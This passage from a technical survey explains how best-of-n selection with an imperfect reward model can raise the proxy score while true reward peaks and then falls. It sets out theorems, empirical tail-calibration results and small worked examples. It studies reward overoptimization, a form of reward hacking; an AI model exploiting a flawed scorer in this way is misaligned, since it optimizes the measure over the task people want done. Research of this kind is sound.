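The curve starts at 0.41 at n = 1, rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 at n = 50 and climbs back to 0.46 at n = 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the four cases by the slope of Q at its two ends. Both slopes are positive here, so their rule wrongly predicts steady improvement. Their proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

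Gui and colleagues prove a version that supplies the missing condition: the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, so does the best-of-n curve, unless it moves in one direction throughout. The reason is easiest to see by adding one sample to a batch of n:

1. The new sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner.

2. The result then moves past quantile u if the old winner was below u and the new one is above it. This has probability uⁿ(1 − u).

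3. The expected change in true reward therefore adds up all the rises and falls of Q, each with weight uⁿ(1 − u).

4. As n grows, the weight shifts towards higher quantiles. If Q rises and then falls, the falling part gains weight relative to the rising part. Once another sample stops helping, further samples never help again.

A developer who knows that Q has a single peak can stop at the first n where another sample no longer raises true reward. This rule may not work on a curve averaged over many prompts, because easy and hard prompts may peak at different quantiles. The average can then have several turning points even if each prompt has only one.

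Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, then used them to select from 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs true reward peaked and then fell, and stopping at the peak avoided the loss. If a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best policy was the base policy with no selection.

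### How often true reward falls

Best-of-n curves fall less often in recent tests with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 responses per prompt to test 13 reward models on each of five tasks, for 65 model-task pairs. For each pair, they compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of responses with the accuracy of all responses, a kind of check they call tail calibration. The top eighth was less accurate than the full set in only six pairs, all on a set of Python programming problems.

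In one of those six pairs, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked clearly at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, so using a large reward model doesn't necessarily prevent the decline.

These tests stop at n = 32, well before the peak in the invented example above. Gui and colleagues also ran a longer test with 256 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and GSM8K. Accuracy showed no statistically clear fall with any of the four reward models when the model received both the question and the answer. When a reward model from the Tulu 3 family received only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6 points by n = 256.

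The missing question was probably not the only cause, because the same reward model showed no clear fall when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual conversation format. The change of format may also have contributed, so a test of a reward model should use the input format the model will receive in practice.

Tail calibration can also guide the choice of n. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to find pairs whose top-scoring responses were worse than average and to choose a smaller batch for them. On the other half, accuracy in these six pairs was 9.2 points higher than with best-of-32. The average gain over all 65 pairs was 0.85 points. A simpler measure, how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, predicted about as well where a smaller batch would help.

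Other reward models can give a different result on the same problems. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran best-of-n on GSM8K with the reward model OASST and several base policies. As n increased, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

### What the average squared error allows

Huang and colleagues ask how much true reward best-of-n can lose if a developer knows only the scorer's mean squared error under the base policy, ε². They compare best-of-n with any better policy the developer might hope to match. They measure how hard that policy is to reach by its coverage coefficient C, the ratio of its probabilities to the base policy's, averaged over its own outputs. A policy that samples only from the best 1% of outputs has C = 100.

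Let R be the largest possible reward. Once n is large enough compared with C, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the better policy's. The second term grows because a larger batch contains more outputs that are scored wrongly. The sum is smallest when n is roughly (RC/ε)^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. This n gives the best guarantee, but true reward may peak at a different n.

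The second term grows much faster than the sub-Gaussian upper bound on selected noise because, like the earlier bound that uses only the variance, it has to allow for rare, large errors.

For example, suppose a scorer misrates one output in a hundred by 0.5 and rates the rest correctly. Its root mean squared error, ε, is 0.05. If the misrated outputs always get the highest scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, and the selected output's error averages 0.32, more than six times ε.

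Huang and colleagues prove that such losses are unavoidable in the worst case. For a given ε and n, they construct a base policy and a scorer for which best-of-n loses at least ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. The loss comes from outputs so rare that only a large batch is likely to contain them. A low average error therefore can't rule out such a loss, but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary reward models cause one.

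Another proposed selection rule penalizes large increases in an output's probability. In best-of-n, n determines both how many outputs are searched and how far selection can go. The proposed rule limits selection with a separate setting, and when that setting is fixed, the rule's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

### How true reward can fall below the ceiling on noise

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible outputs, and the scorer overrates the two rarest.

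| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Wahi also shows that if the errors lie in a range of width M, a policy with KL divergence K from the base policy can raise the average error by at most M√(K/2). The errors here range from −0.1 to 0.9, so M = 1. The next table compares this ceiling, with K_n as the divergence, with the exact selected noise, which is the winner's average error minus the base policy's.

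| Samples n | Average score | Average true reward | Selected noise | Ceiling √(K_n/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.72 |

True reward peaks at n = 8, where the winner is usually the best output, c. By n = 100, the winner is nearly always d or e. From n = 8 to n = 100, the average score rises by 0.17 and the selected noise rises by 0.56, so true reward falls by 0.39. The selected noise is below the ceiling throughout.

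In a second scorer, Wahi places the largest error on the most common output, *a*, which is worthless but gets the top score. True reward falls from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2 and to 0.05 at n = 4. The damage is immediate because *a* is common; an error on a rare output may do little until the batch is large.

The same thing can happen when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose the true reward r is standard normal and the error is e = −2r. The errors have σ = 2, and the score is s = r + e = −r, so best-of-n picks the worst output in the batch. At n = 100, the selected output has an average true reward of about −2.5, compared with about 1.1 for independent normal errors with the same σ.

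| Error, σ = 2 | Selected noise | KL bound | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of quality | 4.49 | 5.38 | +1.12 |
| e = −2r | 5.02 | 5.38 | −2.51 |

The errors have the same distribution in both rows, and the selected noise is similar, but true reward moves in opposite directions. The KL bound uses only the distribution of the errors, so it is the same whether or not the errors depend on quality.

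The bound does limit how far true reward can fall. The winner's score is on average at least as high as that of a random output, so its average true reward can fall by at most the average error in its score. If the errors are sub-Gaussian, the winner's average true reward is therefore never more than σ√(2K_n) below the base policy's. In the second row of the table, the loss is 2.51 and the bound allows up to 5.38. The allowed loss grows with n, so a developer can't use the bound to find where true reward peaks and has to measure quality at different batch sizes.
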